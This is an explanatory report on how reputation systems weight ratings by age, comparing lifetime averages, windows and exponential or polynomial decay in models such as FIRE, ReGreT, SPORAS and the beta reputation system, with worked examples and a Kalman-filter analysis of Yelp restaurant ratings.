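# Recency weighting of ratings in trust and reputation models, and its effect on agent rankings

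## What is a reputation score, and why does the age of a rating matter?

A reputation system collects reports about how people or programs behaved in past dealings and turns them into a score that strangers can consult. Online marketplaces rely on such systems, and researchers have designed others for file-sharing networks and for software programs that buy services from one another. In all these settings, someone has to commit before they can check what they will get. A buyer pays before the parcel arrives, and a file-sharing user downloads a file before they can check that it matches its name. In the basic system described in Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd's (2007) survey of the field, parties rate each other after a transaction, and the combined ratings help others decide whether to deal with them.

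An agent is the party that receives ratings, such as a seller, a network peer, a software program or an AI system. Its reputation score is the single number that the reputation system computes from those ratings.

Many systems give last week's rating more influence than one from three years ago, or drop the older rating altogether. The choice of rule affects how well a score predicts an agent's behaviour and how much the agent stands to lose by behaving badly. It can also change which of two agents scores higher.

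### Ratings and the decisions they inform

A rating is one party's evaluation of an agent's performance in one interaction. *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents FIRE, a model for networks of independently owned programs that can join and leave at will. FIRE stores each rating as a record of the rater, the agent, the interaction, the aspect of performance rated, and a value between −1 (absolutely negative) and +1 (absolutely positive). For example, a program that subscribes to a news service might rate each item for topicality, quality and honesty. A rule based on age also needs the time at which the rater recorded the rating.

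Consumer sites collect simpler ratings. An eBay buyer has sixty days after a purchase to leave a positive, neutral or negative rating, and many other sites use one to five stars. Sites also differ in who may rate whom, as the economist Tadelis explains in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*. Sellers on Amazon's marketplace do not rate buyers, whereas Airbnb hosts and guests rate each other, because a guest can damage a flat and a host can misdescribe it.

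People use the resulting scores to pick the best agent, or to set a minimum score below which they will not deal with an agent. An example from Tadelis shows where such a minimum comes from. A buyer values an item at $25 and can have it for $15, but must pay first. The buyer gains $10 if the seller ships the item and loses $15 if the seller keeps the money and sends nothing. A buyer who cares only about the average outcome should pay when the chance of delivery is at least 60%, where the expected gain (0.6 × $10) equals the expected loss (0.4 × $15).

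The minimum reliability a person will accept depends on the stakes. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) gives the example of an old rope hanging from a third-floor window. Someone who refuses to climb down it in a fire drill may sensibly use it in a real fire, although their opinion of the rope has not changed. A reputation score only estimates reliability, so the decision to rely on an agent also depends on how bad failure would be and what the alternatives are.

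### Trust and reputation

The research literature distinguishes trust from reputation by the source of the information, though the two words overlap in everyday speech. Trust draws on the evaluator's own dealings with an agent, while reputation draws on what other people report. Jøsang illustrates the difference with two sentences: "I trust you because of your good reputation" and "I trust you despite your bad reputation." The speaker of the second sentence has private knowledge, perhaps from years of acquaintance, and gives it more weight than other people's opinions.

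A score that a single evaluator computes from its own experience alone is usually called a trust value. Evaluators generally give their own experience more weight than second-hand reports, since they know how they got it and what standard they applied. But they often have no experience of their own to use. Dellarocas (2003), in *The Digitization of Word of Mouth*, cites a five-month set of eBay data in which 89% of buyer–seller pairs traded only once. Most of those buyers had only the reports of strangers to rely on, and strangers can be careless, hard to please or dishonest.

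On a marketplace, a central operator gathers all the ratings and publishes one score that everyone sees. In a network without an operator, each participant keeps its own records and asks others for theirs, so two participants may hold different scores for the same agent at the same time. The age of a rating matters in both cases, and it matters as much for ratings based on an evaluator's own experience as for those reported by others.

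### Three ways to average one history

Most of the scores at issue are averages, and one formula covers them. Let v₁, v₂, …, vₙ be the ratings an agent has received, and give each a weight w₁, w₂, …, wₙ that is zero or more. Then

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

This is the weighted mean, which Huynh and colleagues use for every component of FIRE. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score on the same scale as the ratings. The weights can reflect anything that makes one rating more relevant than another, including the rater's credibility, but this report focuses on the rating's age.

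The lifetime average gives every rating a weight of 1. A window gives a weight of 1 to the last T ratings, or to those from a fixed recent period, and 0 to the rest. A time-weighted average weights each rating by its age, usually giving a rating less weight the older it is. A common method multiplies the weight by a fixed decay factor r, between 0 and 1, at each step into the past.

Suppose an agent's ratings on a five-star scale, from oldest to newest, are 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1. The table shows this history's score under each of the three rules, with a window of three ratings and a decay factor of 0.5.

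| Rating | Stars | Weight, lifetime average | Weight, window of three | Weight, time-weighted (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Second | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Newest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total weight** | | 5 | 3 | 1.94 |
| **Score** | | **3.40** | **2.33** | **2.03** |

The agent has been getting worse, but the lifetime average doesn't show it. If the same five ratings had arrived in the opposite order, with the agent improving from one star to five, the lifetime average would still be 3.40, while the windowed average would be 4.67 and the time-weighted average 4.55. An equal-weight mean doesn't depend on the order of the ratings, so a system has to use the dates to distinguish a declining agent from an improving one.

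An average also doesn't show how many ratings it is based on. Huynh and colleagues point out that a perfect score from one rating should not inspire as much confidence as a perfect score from ten, so FIRE reports a reliability value with each score. Part of that value depends on 1 − e^(−γW), where W is the total weight of the ratings and γ is a constant set by the designer. This expression is 0 when there are no ratings and approaches 1 as W grows. Old ratings add little to W, so FIRE marks an agent's score as less reliable when its ratings are old, even if there are many of them.

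Some sites publish a sum instead of an average, or alongside one. eBay's feedback score is the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones over the seller's whole history, while the percentage of positive ratings shown with it covers only the last twelve months. A sum favors sellers with many ratings, so a seller with 1,000 positive and 50 negative ratings scores 950, while a seller with 100 positive ratings and no negative ones scores 100.

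### Prediction and incentive

People want a reputation score to predict how an agent will behave in its next interaction and to give the agent a reason to behave well.

Buyers need predictions because sellers may have what economists call hidden information. An Airbnb host may know that the heating is broken and say nothing, so the guest would like to find out from earlier guests. Sellers also need an incentive to behave well because buyers can't observe everything they do, a problem called hidden action. The host of a good flat may skimp on cleaning between stays because the next guest cannot see the flat before paying. This temptation to cut quality or cheat unobserved is called moral hazard. A forecast alone does not remove it; the host also has to expect that skimping will lead to fewer future bookings.

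In Tadelis's example, a seller offers an item for $15 that costs $5 to ship, so an honest sale earns $10 and keeping the money without shipping earns $15. A seller who cares only about profit and has one sale to make will cheat. If there are two sales a month apart, and the second buyer knows how the first went, cheating at once earns $15 and then nothing, because the second buyer stays away. Shipping the first item earns $10, and the seller can then earn $15 by cheating the second buyer, since no third sale is expected. Honesty in the first month pays if the seller values $15 next month at $5 or more today, which means valuing a dollar next month at a third of a dollar or more today. The two buyers can be different people, as long as the second learns what happened to the first, and a reputation system provides that information.

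Researchers differ over which of these purposes comes first. Huynh and colleagues define a trust value purely as a forecast of the rating an agent can expect in a future interaction. Jøsang and colleagues describe the incentive for good behaviour as a "natural side effect" of helping people choose. Dellarocas, writing from economics, starts with the problem of getting self-interested people to behave well when they could gain in the short term by cheating. Two people may therefore disagree about a weighting rule without either being wrong, if one judges it by its forecasting error and the other by the behaviour it brings about.

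A score can serve one of its two purposes well and the other badly. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and an agent has a thousand perfect ones. One complete failure lowers its lifetime average from 1 to 0.999. If the agent's quality never changes, that average is a sound forecast, because a single failure in 1,001 dealings is weak evidence about the next one. But it gives the agent almost no incentive to perform well, since failing a customer on purpose lowers the score by only a thousandth of a point.

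At the opposite extreme, a site could publish only the latest rating. That would make a poor forecast because it would depend on one customer's mood. Yet Dellarocas reports a theoretical model of a marketplace, with opportunistic sellers and ratings that sometimes misreport their effort, in which publishing only the latest rating sustains cooperation just as well as summarising a longer run of recent ones. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business, in *Research by Chrysanthos Dellarocas*, he also found circumstances in which a market works more efficiently if it updates traders' profiles less often, although a buyer who only wants a forecast would always prefer immediate updates.

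### The case for discounting old ratings, and the case against

The most common argument for discounting older ratings is that agents change. A restaurant loses its chef, a seller takes on more orders than it can pack, or a program's owner installs a new version. Such a change in an agent's true quality or behaviour is called drift. According to *Reputation*, a review of the field by Taylor, Barakat and colleagues (2018), a simple average of the whole record suits a stable environment, but once an agent's performance has drifted, ratings from before the change are less relevant to the next interaction than ratings from after it.

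An agent's surroundings can also change, even if the agent does not. A courier who was quick on empty roads may be slow in heavy traffic. Huynh and colleagues give this, along with finite memory, as a reason for FIRE to keep only a limited number of the latest ratings for each agent.

Favoring recent ratings also gives agents a reason to keep trying. An agent with a long good record can coast on it, since each new rating barely moves the average. Dellarocas describes established firms as tempted to "rest on the laurels", and sees publishing only recent ratings as a remedy, because the record then never becomes long enough to protect them. This argument applies even when the agent's abilities have not changed.

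However, discounting a rating discards part of its information, which has no benefit if the agent has not changed. Statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted ratings that would give an average as precise as the weighted one. For the five ratings in the table, a decay factor of 0.5 gives an effective sample size of about 2.8, and it never exceeds 3 however long the history grows. The score therefore becomes more sensitive to each new rating. If the agent in the table received one more rating, of five stars, its lifetime average would rise from 3.40 to 3.67, but its time-weighted average would rise from 2.03 to 3.54.

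Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, estimate from a model of eBay that the likelihood of judging a seller's type correctly is above 95% after 25 transactions. The comparison is loose because not every transaction produces a rating, but a rule that never retains more than three ratings' worth of evidence loses much of what a buyer could have learned about a seller who stays the same.

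Discounting reduces the weight of old bad ratings as well as good ones. This is desirable if the agent has reformed, but it also lets an agent cheat, wait for the bad rating to lose its weight, and cheat again.

Age is also only a proxy for relevance. Taylor and colleagues observe that an old rating from the same context may be more useful than a new one from a different context. Someone about to buy an expensive camera from a seller learns more from a three-year-old rating of a camera sale than from last week's rating of a phone case. They suggest that a system that records what each transaction was about could weight ratings by similarity to the current transaction instead of recency.

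## How are ratings weighted by age?

The most direct way to weight a rating by age is to use its date, because later dates are larger numbers. ReGreT, a 2001 reputation model for communities of software programs, can work this way. Each program keeps a database of its past dealings and scores a partner by a weighted mean of the ratings in it. Sabater and Sierra's *REGRET* requires only that the weights favor recent ratings. It gives the simple example tᵢ/t, where tᵢ is when the program recorded the rating and t is the current time.

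### Timestamps as weights

A weighted mean divides by the total weight, so the current time t cancels. Each rating's share of the score is its own timestamp divided by the sum of all the timestamps:

share of rating i = tᵢ / (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

Huynh and colleagues, who replaced this rule when they designed FIRE, show what goes wrong with it. Two ratings from times 1 and 2 get shares of 1/3 and 2/3, so the newer one counts twice as much. If the same two ratings arrive at times 100 and 101, their shares are 100/201 and 101/201, which are almost equal. The ratings are one unit of time apart in both cases, yet the difference between their shares falls from 1/3 to 1/201, or about 0.005. (Huynh and colleagues print the second difference as 1/10100, which is 1/100 − 1/101. The correct figure is fifty times larger, though still tiny beside 1/3.)

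Many systems store a date as a Unix timestamp, the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and on these systems the rule gives something very close to a lifetime average. The timestamp is now about 1.8 billion, and a year adds only about 32 million. A rating from a year ago therefore keeps 98% of the weight of a new one, and a rating from ten years ago keeps 82%. A rating would have to date from 1998 to have half the weight of a new one.

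The result also depends on the date from which time is counted. If a marketplace opened two years ago and counts time from its opening day, a year-old rating has 50% of the weight of a new one instead of 98%, even though the agent and its ratings are the same.

Sabater and Sierra avoided the problem in their marketplace experiment, in which a trader behaves well for 66 ratings and badly for the next 134. They used each rating's place in the order of arrival as its time, and counted only about the last 20 ratings. By the hundredth rating, the oldest one still counted had about 80% of the newest one's weight, and by the two-hundredth about 90%. The score fell quickly once the trader turned bad, almost entirely because older ratings were ignored. Their general formula accepts any weighting function that favors recent ratings, so a designer can choose a better one and keep the rest of the model.

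### Exponential decay

FIRE computes the weight from the rating's age, which is the current time minus the time of the rating:

weight = e^(−age/λ)

The designer chooses the constant λ to suit the application. In an example from Huynh and colleagues, a rating from five days ago should count half as much as one from today, which requires λ = −5/ln(0.5), or about 7.2 days. With this five-day half-life, a ten-day-old rating has a quarter of the weight of a new one and a thirty-day-old rating has 1/64. The same rule can be written as multiplying the weight each day by a decay factor r = e^(−1/λ), which is about 0.87 here.

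Under exponential decay, the relative weights of two ratings don't depend on the date from which time is measured. With a five-day half-life, if two ratings arrive a day apart, the older gets 46.5% of their combined weight and the newer gets 53.5%, whether they arrive on days 1 and 2 or on days 100 and 101.

Huynh and colleagues chose an exponential because they consider a gap between two recent events more significant than an equal gap between two old ones. The difference in weight does shrink with age, from 0.13 between today's rating and yesterday's to 0.002 between ratings from 30 and 31 days ago. But a weighted mean depends on the ratios between weights, and a rating always has 1.15 times the weight of one that is a day older. A one-day gap therefore makes the same relative difference to the score however long ago it occurred.

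### When no new ratings arrive

Huynh and colleagues also object that timestamp weights ignore the current time. They imagine a person with two experiences, one from year 1 and one from year 2. In year 2, the second should have much more influence than the first, but by year 20 both are old and should have similarly little influence. ReGreT's example rule gives the first experience 1/3 of the weight and the second 2/3 in both year 2 and year 20.

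Exponential decay does not remove this problem from the score. The weight e^(−(t−tᵢ)/λ) is the product of e^(−t/λ) and e^(tᵢ/λ). The first factor is the same for every rating, so it cancels when the formula divides by the total weight. The second factor depends only on when the rating arrived.

Suppose an agent gets a rating of +1 on day 0 and −1 on day 5, and the half-life is five days. On day 5 the weights are 0.5 and 1, so the score is (0.5 − 1)/1.5, or −0.33. By day 35 the weights have shrunk to 1/128 and 1/64, but the second is still twice the first, so the score stays at −0.33 until the agent gets a new rating.

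Unlike its score, FIRE's reliability value changes as the ratings age, so readers need it to tell a fresh record from a stale one. Its main component, 1 − e^(−γW), depends on the total weight W. In the example, W falls from 1.5 to 0.02 over the thirty days, and with γ = 1 this component falls from 0.78 to 0.02. The other component measures how much the ratings disagree with one another, and it stays fixed for the same reason as the score.

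FIRE's overall score can still change while an agent is idle, because it combines several sources and weights each by its reliability. These sources include the evaluator's own experience and a set of general rules that do not age, such as a rule that ordinary sellers deliver slightly lower quality than they promise. Suppose the evaluator's experience of a seller gives a score of 0.8 with reliability 0.9, a rule gives −0.2 with reliability 0.2, and the two sources are otherwise equally important. The overall score is 0.62. If the reliability of the experience drops to 0.05 as it ages, the overall score falls to 0, although the scores from the two sources have not changed.

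A weight that flattens with age gives the result that Huynh and colleagues wanted in their twenty-year example. One such weight is 1/(1 + age/5), with age in days. It also halves after five days, but each further halving takes longer. For the agent with ratings of +1 and −1, the score on day 5 is again −0.33. By day 35 the weights are nearly equal, at 1/8 and 1/7, and the score has risen to −0.07. It continues to approach 0, the plain average of the two ratings. An agent whose latest ratings are its worst can thus improve its score by doing nothing, which it can't do under exponential decay.

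In *Forward decay*, a paper on data streams, Cormode, Shkapenyuk and colleagues (2009) observe that exponential decay is the common choice in practice, although polynomial decay and other functions are also useful. They attribute this to measuring age backward from the present. Each item's age then changes constantly, which makes most weights based on it difficult to compute on a large scale.

### Updating the score one rating at a time

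Exponential decay avoids most of that work because every weight shrinks by the same factor at each step. A system doesn't have to store the individual ratings or recalculate their weights. It needs only two running totals, the weighted sum of the ratings (S) and the total weight (W). When a new rating v arrives, the system updates both and divides:

S ← r × S + v

W ← r × W + 1

score = S / W

The same calculation fits on one line:

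new score = old score + (v − old score) / W

Each new rating closes 1/W of the gap between the current score and that rating, where W is the total weight after the update. Under a lifetime average, W is the number of ratings, so the thousandth rating closes a thousandth of the gap. Under exponential decay with factor r, W cannot exceed 1/(1−r). With r = 0.9 that limit is 10, so a new rating closes at least a tenth of the gap, however long the agent's history.

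SPORAS, a reputation system for online communities, uses an update of this kind with two additions. Zacharia and Maes (2000), in *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms*, give newcomers a score of 0 and set the maximum, D, at 3,000. Ratings run from 0.1 (terrible) to 1 (perfect), and each one changes the score as follows:

new score = old score + (1/θ) × Φ × R × (v − old score/D)

The constant θ sets the length of the system's memory. R is the rater's reputation score, so a respected member's rating has more effect than a newcomer's. Φ is a damping function that slows changes in the scores of agents near the top of the scale. It stays above 0.9 until an agent reaches three quarters of the maximum score, and falls to 0.5 at the maximum.

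SPORAS has no single decay factor, because the influence older ratings lose depends partly on who gives the new one. A new rating closes a fraction Φ × (R/D)/θ of the gap between the agent's current score and the new rating, where R is the rater's score and D is the maximum score. Older ratings therefore lose influence faster when a respected member rates the agent than when a little-known one does. With θ = 10, an agent with a score of 2,400 that receives the worst possible rating loses about 180 points if the rater has the maximum score, and about 90 if the rater's score is 1,500. A rating from someone whose own score is 0 has no effect, so if every member were a newcomer with a score of 0, no score could ever change. In their first simulation, Zacharia and Maes started every user at 300.

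The damping makes the scores of well-established agents steadier, as in the Elo and Glicko systems for ranking chess players, which Zacharia and Maes cite as models. Discounting old ratings is partly meant to stop agents from coasting on a good record, but with damping, the scores of the agents with the most opportunity to coast respond least to new ratings.

### Windows

When a new rating enters a window of T ratings, the oldest one drops out, and the score changes by the difference between the two, divided by T. This change therefore depends partly on what the agent did T ratings ago.

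If an agent with a long history of perfect ratings of 1 receives a single 0 for a failure, its score under a window of ten drops to 0.9 and stays there for the next nine perfect ratings. The tenth pushes the failure out of the window, and the score returns to 1. With exponential decay at r = 0.8, the failure lowers the score further at first, to 0.8, but the score starts to recover with the next rating. After ten perfect ratings it is 0.98, and it keeps approaching 1 without quite reaching it.

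A system with a window also has to store every rating in the window so that it can identify which value to remove. If the window is a period of time, as with eBay's twelve-month percentage, the number of ratings varies. A busy seller may have thousands, while a seller who has been inactive for the whole period has none and therefore no score.

Designers sometimes combine the two methods, as FIRE does by applying exponential weights to its limited store of recent ratings. The score can still jump when an old rating drops out of the store, unless that rating's weight is already close to zero. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a program could store fewer ratings when the agents around it change their behaviour often.

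### The beta reputation system with forgetting

Many trust models record each interaction simply as a success or a failure and estimate the probability that the next one will succeed. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, compute this estimate from the number of successes, p, and the number of failures, n:

score = (p + 1) / (p + n + 2)

A new agent scores 0.5, and one success raises its score to 0.67 rather than 1. The score is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is given the evidence. The curve starts flat, since every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, and narrows as evidence accumulates. The counts of successes and failures need not be whole numbers. A partly satisfactory interaction can add 0.5 to each, and an expensive purchase can count for more than a cheap one.

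Jøsang and Ismail then add forgetting by multiplying both p and n by the decay factor r before adding each new result. They prefer this recursive form because otherwise the system would have to keep every rating forever. The decay does not apply to the 1 and the 2 in the formula.

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone's *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (2009) gives an example with a decay factor r of 0.5, in which an agent succeeds five times and then fails once. After the five successes, the weighted success count p is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 1.94. The failure halves p and sets the weighted failure count n to 1.

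| | p with decay | n with decay | Score, r = 0.5 | Score, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After five successes | 1.94 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| After one failure | 0.97 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With decay, one failure slightly outweighs the five successes before it, so the agent's score returns almost exactly to a newcomer's. ElSalamouny and colleagues note that this may or may not be appropriate, depending on whether the agent's behaviour changes.

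Forgetting also limits how high a score can go. Under exponential decay, p can never exceed 1/(1−r), so the score of an agent that has only successes approaches (2−r)/(3−2r). This limit is 0.92 for r = 0.9, 0.75 for r = 0.5, and 0.67 if the system keeps only the latest rating. A buyer who requires a score of at least 0.95 would therefore reject every agent at r = 0.9. For any agent to qualify, the decay factor would have to be above 0.944. The limit comes from the 1 and 2 added in the score formula, since a plain time-weighted average of perfect ratings is perfect at any decay factor.

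### Decay per rating and decay per day

In the beta reputation system, a rating loses weight each time another one arrives, while in FIRE it loses weight as time passes. The two methods would be equivalent if all agents received ratings at the same steady rate, but some agents receive ratings much more often than others.

Suppose one seller receives 100 ratings a day and another receives one a month. With a half-life of ten ratings, a complaint loses half its weight in under two and a half hours for the busy seller and in ten months for the slow one. A seller who can arrange many small sales can therefore dilute a bad rating quickly. With a half-life of thirty days, both complaints fade at the same speed, but the slow seller's score is based on much less evidence. The total weight of the slow seller's ratings never exceeds 2, compared with up to about 4,400 for the busy seller.

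Jøsang and Haller, in *Dirichlet Reputation Systems*, move from decay per rating to decay per period. Their system extends the beta method from two outcomes to any number of rating levels, such as one to five stars. At the end of each period it multiplies the accumulated ratings by the decay factor once and then adds all the ratings from that period. For an agent with one success and no failures per period and r = 0.9, the score settles at 11/12, or 0.917. (The formula that Jøsang and Haller print for this limit contains an extra factor of r and would give 0.909.)

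Because the starting values in systems like these do not fade, decay by time also moves an idle agent's score back toward the base rate, the score that the system gives an agent before any evidence arrives. With two outcomes and a base rate of 0.5, an agent whose record consists of successes with a total weight of 18 scores 0.95. After one half-life without new ratings it scores 0.91, and after three it scores 0.76. A record of failures with the same total weight gives a score of 0.05, which rises to 0.24 after three half-lives without any new successes. Jøsang and Haller suggest that an operator could set the base rate to the community's average score, in which case idle agents would drift toward that average.

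Lim Choi Keung and Griffiths (2008), in *Using Recency and Relevance to Assess Trust and Reputation*, apply the same idea to trust values that an evaluator computes from its own experience. In their model, the weight of an interaction depends on how long ago it took place and how often the evaluator deals with that agent. When there are few recent interactions, the trust value returns to the evaluator's initial trust in a stranger.

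These models include staleness in the score, whereas FIRE reports it separately. A single number is easier to use, but it doesn't show why a score is middling. An agent with a score of 0.76 may have an excellent record that is out of date, or it may be failing a quarter of its customers today. People could tell the two cases apart using FIRE's two numbers, as long as they looked at both.

### Total weight and effective sample size

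Total weight and effective sample size both describe how much evidence a time-weighted average contains, but they are different quantities. For a long history under decay factor r, the total weight is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1−r)

At r = 0.9 this comes to 10. It builds up quickly, reaching 9 after 22 ratings, and further ratings add almost nothing.

To derive the effective sample size, suppose the agent's quality is constant and its ratings vary independently around that quality with variance s². The average of N equally weighted ratings has variance s²/N. A weighted average has variance s² × (sum of squared weights)/(sum of weights)². Setting the two equal gives

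N = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Under exponential decay, the weights sum to 1/(1−r). The squared weights (1, r², r⁴ and so on) sum to 1/(1−r²). The effective sample size is therefore (1−r²)/(1−r)², which simplifies to (1+r)/(1−r). At r = 0.9 it is 19, almost twice the total weight.

| Decay factor r | Half-life, in ratings | Total weight | Effective sample size | Highest possible beta score |
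|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 19 | 0.92 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 199 | 0.99 |

For a window of T ratings, both quantities equal T. A window of 20 ratings, like the one Sabater and Sierra used, is therefore as precise as exponential decay with r = 19/21, or about 0.905.

The literature sometimes conflates the total weight of the ratings with the effective number of observations. To measure how reliable a score is in SPORAS, Zacharia and Maes use a decay factor r and call 1/(1−r) the "effective number of observations". That expression is the total weight, and it understates the precision of the average by nearly half when r is close to 1.

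Similarly, the width of the beta reputation system's curve depends on the total weight, p + n, so at r = 0.9 the curve never becomes narrower than it would after ten ratings without decay. (ElSalamouny and colleagues print eight, but their formula gives ten.) If the agent's behaviour is constant, the weighted average behind the curve is as precise as an unweighted average of 19 ratings, so the curve is wider than it needs to be. The extra width could allow for the chance that the agent has changed, but the formula doesn't base it on how likely that is.

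The difference is greatest for an agent that has been idle. Suppose an agent received 1,024 ratings at about the same time, ten half-lives ago. Each now has a weight of 1/1,024, so the total weight is 1, but the effective sample size is still 1,024. A second agent with a single rating from today has a total weight of 1 and an effective sample size of 1. FIRE's expression 1 − e^(−γW) depends only on total weight, so it gives both records the same reliability. This greatly understates the reliability of the first agent's record if its behaviour has stayed the same, but may be reasonable if the agent has had time to change.

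## When do recent ratings predict behaviour better, and how fast should old ones fade?

To predict an agent's next performance, a score has to estimate the agent's current quality from past ratings. A past rating can differ from current quality because of noise, such as the rater's mood, standards or luck, or because the agent may have changed since. Averaging more ratings reduces the error from noise, because random deviations tend to cancel, but it also brings in older ratings, which increases the error from change.

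Suppose an agent's first hundred ratings average 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its quality then drops to 0.6 and stays there. Ten ratings later, its lifetime average will be about 0.87. A time-weighted average will be about 0.70 with a decay factor r of 0.9, and 0.60 with r = 0.5. If single ratings vary around the agent's quality with a standard deviation of 0.3, chance typically moves the score by 0.17 at r = 0.5, by 0.07 at r = 0.9 and by 0.03 under the lifetime average. A lower decay factor therefore reduces bias, the systematic error from outdated ratings, but increases variance, the random movement in the score.

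If an agent's behaviour never changes, old ratings add no bias, and the lifetime average has the lowest variance of any weighted average, as long as the ratings are independent and equally noisy.

### Steady drift

The simplest model of drift is a random walk, in which quality moves up or down by a random amount between ratings, regardless of earlier moves. How fast old ratings should fade then depends on the noise variance, which measures how widely ratings scatter around the agent's quality at the time, and the drift variance, which measures how far quality tends to move between one rating and the next. Let q be the drift variance divided by the noise variance.

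If the noise and the moves both follow normal distributions, the Kalman filter gives the smallest mean squared error of any method. Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012), in *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, use it to score restaurants. Like the running update for exponential decay, it moves the score part of the way toward each new rating:

new score = old score + K × (new rating − old score)

The filter recalculates K, the weight on the newest rating, each time a rating arrives, based on how uncertain the score is. Let U be the variance of the score's error just before a rating arrives, in units of the noise variance. The filter sets K = U/(U + 1), so a new rating moves the score more when the score is more uncertain. The new rating cuts the error variance from U to K. Drift then adds q before the next rating, so the next U is K + q.

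After many ratings, the gain in certainty from each rating exactly offsets the loss from drift, and K stops changing. At that point K = (K + q)/(K + q + 1), which rearranges to K² + qK − q = 0. The positive solution is

K = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

When K is constant, the filter is a time-weighted average with decay factor r = 1 − K. Exponential decay is therefore the best long-run rule for an agent whose quality follows a random walk.

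For example, if q = 0.01, the standard deviation of each move is a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise. Then q² + 4q = 0.0401, whose square root is 0.2002, and K = (0.2002 − 0.01)/2, or about 0.095. The best decay factor is 0.905, with a half-life of 6.9 ratings and an effective sample size of 20. When q is small, K is close to the square root of q, so quadrupling the drift variance about doubles the best weight for the newest rating.

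K falls towards a steady value as ratings accumulate. With q = 0.01 and no prior information about the agent, the first rating gets a weight of 1 when it arrives, the second 0.50, the fifth 0.21 and the tenth 0.13. Under a lifetime average, these weights would be 1, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10. The best rule is therefore almost the same as a plain average for an agent with only a few ratings, and discounting older ratings starts to matter as the history grows.

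The next table shows the long-run mean squared error for several decay factors when q = 0.01, in units of the noise variance.

| Decay factor r | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.003 | 0.337 |
| 0.7 | 0.176 | 0.010 | 0.186 |
| 0.85 | 0.081 | 0.026 | 0.107 |
| 0.905 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| 0.95 | 0.026 | 0.093 | 0.118 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.493 | 0.498 |

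A designer doesn't need to find the best factor exactly, since any value from 0.85 to 0.95 keeps the total error within 25% of the minimum. Values much higher or lower than that increase the error substantially.

The table gives no long-run error for the lifetime average because that error never levels off. With q = 0.01, it falls to 0.11 after 17 ratings, then rises to 0.34 after 100 and 3.3 after 1,000. At that point the newest rating alone, with an error of 1, is more accurate than the average of all 1,000. Averaging only the latest 17 ratings keeps the error at 0.11, about 16% above that of the best exponential rule. For small q, the best window contains roughly √(3/q) ratings.

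### Restaurants on Yelp

Dai and colleagues applied the filter to all the ratings that Yelp displayed for Seattle restaurants in February 2010. The data cover 134,730 ratings of 4,101 restaurants over 64 months. Their model also corrects for habitually harsh or lenient reviewers, gives more weight to more precise reviewers, and allows earlier ratings to influence later ones.

A model that lets restaurant quality change every quarter fits the ratings much better than one that keeps quality fixed. Its log-likelihood, a measure of fit, is higher by 453, far more than one extra parameter would add by chance. Consecutive ratings can also be similar because reviewers copy one another, so Dai and colleagues use the time between reviews to separate the two effects. If restaurants change, two consecutive reviews written a week apart should agree more than two written a year apart, whereas copying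 depends on what earlier reviewers wrote, however long ago.

The estimated noise in diners' ratings has a standard deviation of 0.90 to 0.98 stars, while restaurant quality moves by a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13 stars per quarter. Independent quarterly moves partly cancel, so their standard deviation grows with the square root of time, and the yearly figure should be 0.24 to 0.27 stars. Dai and colleagues instead multiply the quarterly figure by four and get about half a star per year. Restaurant quality therefore changes slowly compared with how much diners disagree.

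Because drift depends on elapsed time, the filter gives a new rating more weight after a long gap. Suppose drift is 0.135 stars per quarter, spread evenly over time, and noise is 0.98 stars. Ignoring the corrections for individual reviewers, ratings should then have a half-life of about 5 reviews, or 15 months, for a restaurant with one review per quarter. For a restaurant with ten reviews per month, the half-life should be about 28 reviews, or less than 3 months. A single half-life would therefore not suit both restaurants, whether it was set in ratings or in days.

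To see how much the weighting matters, Dai and colleagues compared the plain average with the filtered one for the 3,345 restaurants that had at least three reviews. A typical restaurant's ratings fall as it accumulates reviews, and the results depend on how one interprets this decline. Restaurants may get worse, or later reviewers may be harsher than the enthusiasts who come first. Because the data fit both explanations, Dai and colleagues report results for each. The table shows how often the two averages differ by more than 0.15 stars.

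| Ratings compared | If restaurants get worse | If later reviewers are harsher |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 years after a restaurant's first review | 4% | 10% |
| 2 to 4 years after | 19% | 48% |
| More than 4 years after | 30% | 73% |
| Each restaurant's latest review | 19% | 41% |

The gap widens as restaurants get older, which is what the random-walk model predicts for a lifetime average. By the latest review, the gap exceeds 0.25 stars for 5% of restaurants under the first explanation and 19% under the second.

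The two explanations also call for opposite corrections. The plain average tends to be too high if restaurants get worse, because it still includes ratings from when they were better, and too low if later reviewers are harsher. Much of the 41% figure therefore comes from correcting for harsh reviewers. Discounting old ratings would make that error worse, because it would give the harshest reviewers the most weight. The 19% figure is a better guide to what a site could gain from taking the age of ratings into account.

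Averaging only the ratings from a recent window did worse than averaging all of them. Across all the ratings, and assuming that restaurants get worse, the plain average differed from the filtered one by more than 0.15 stars in 14% of cases. This rose to 20% for an average of the last 18 months, 24% for 12 months and 34% for 6 months. The median restaurant received only about one review per month, so a six-month window often contained a handful of ratings. Individual ratings were so noisy that discarding the older ones lost more accuracy than it gained.

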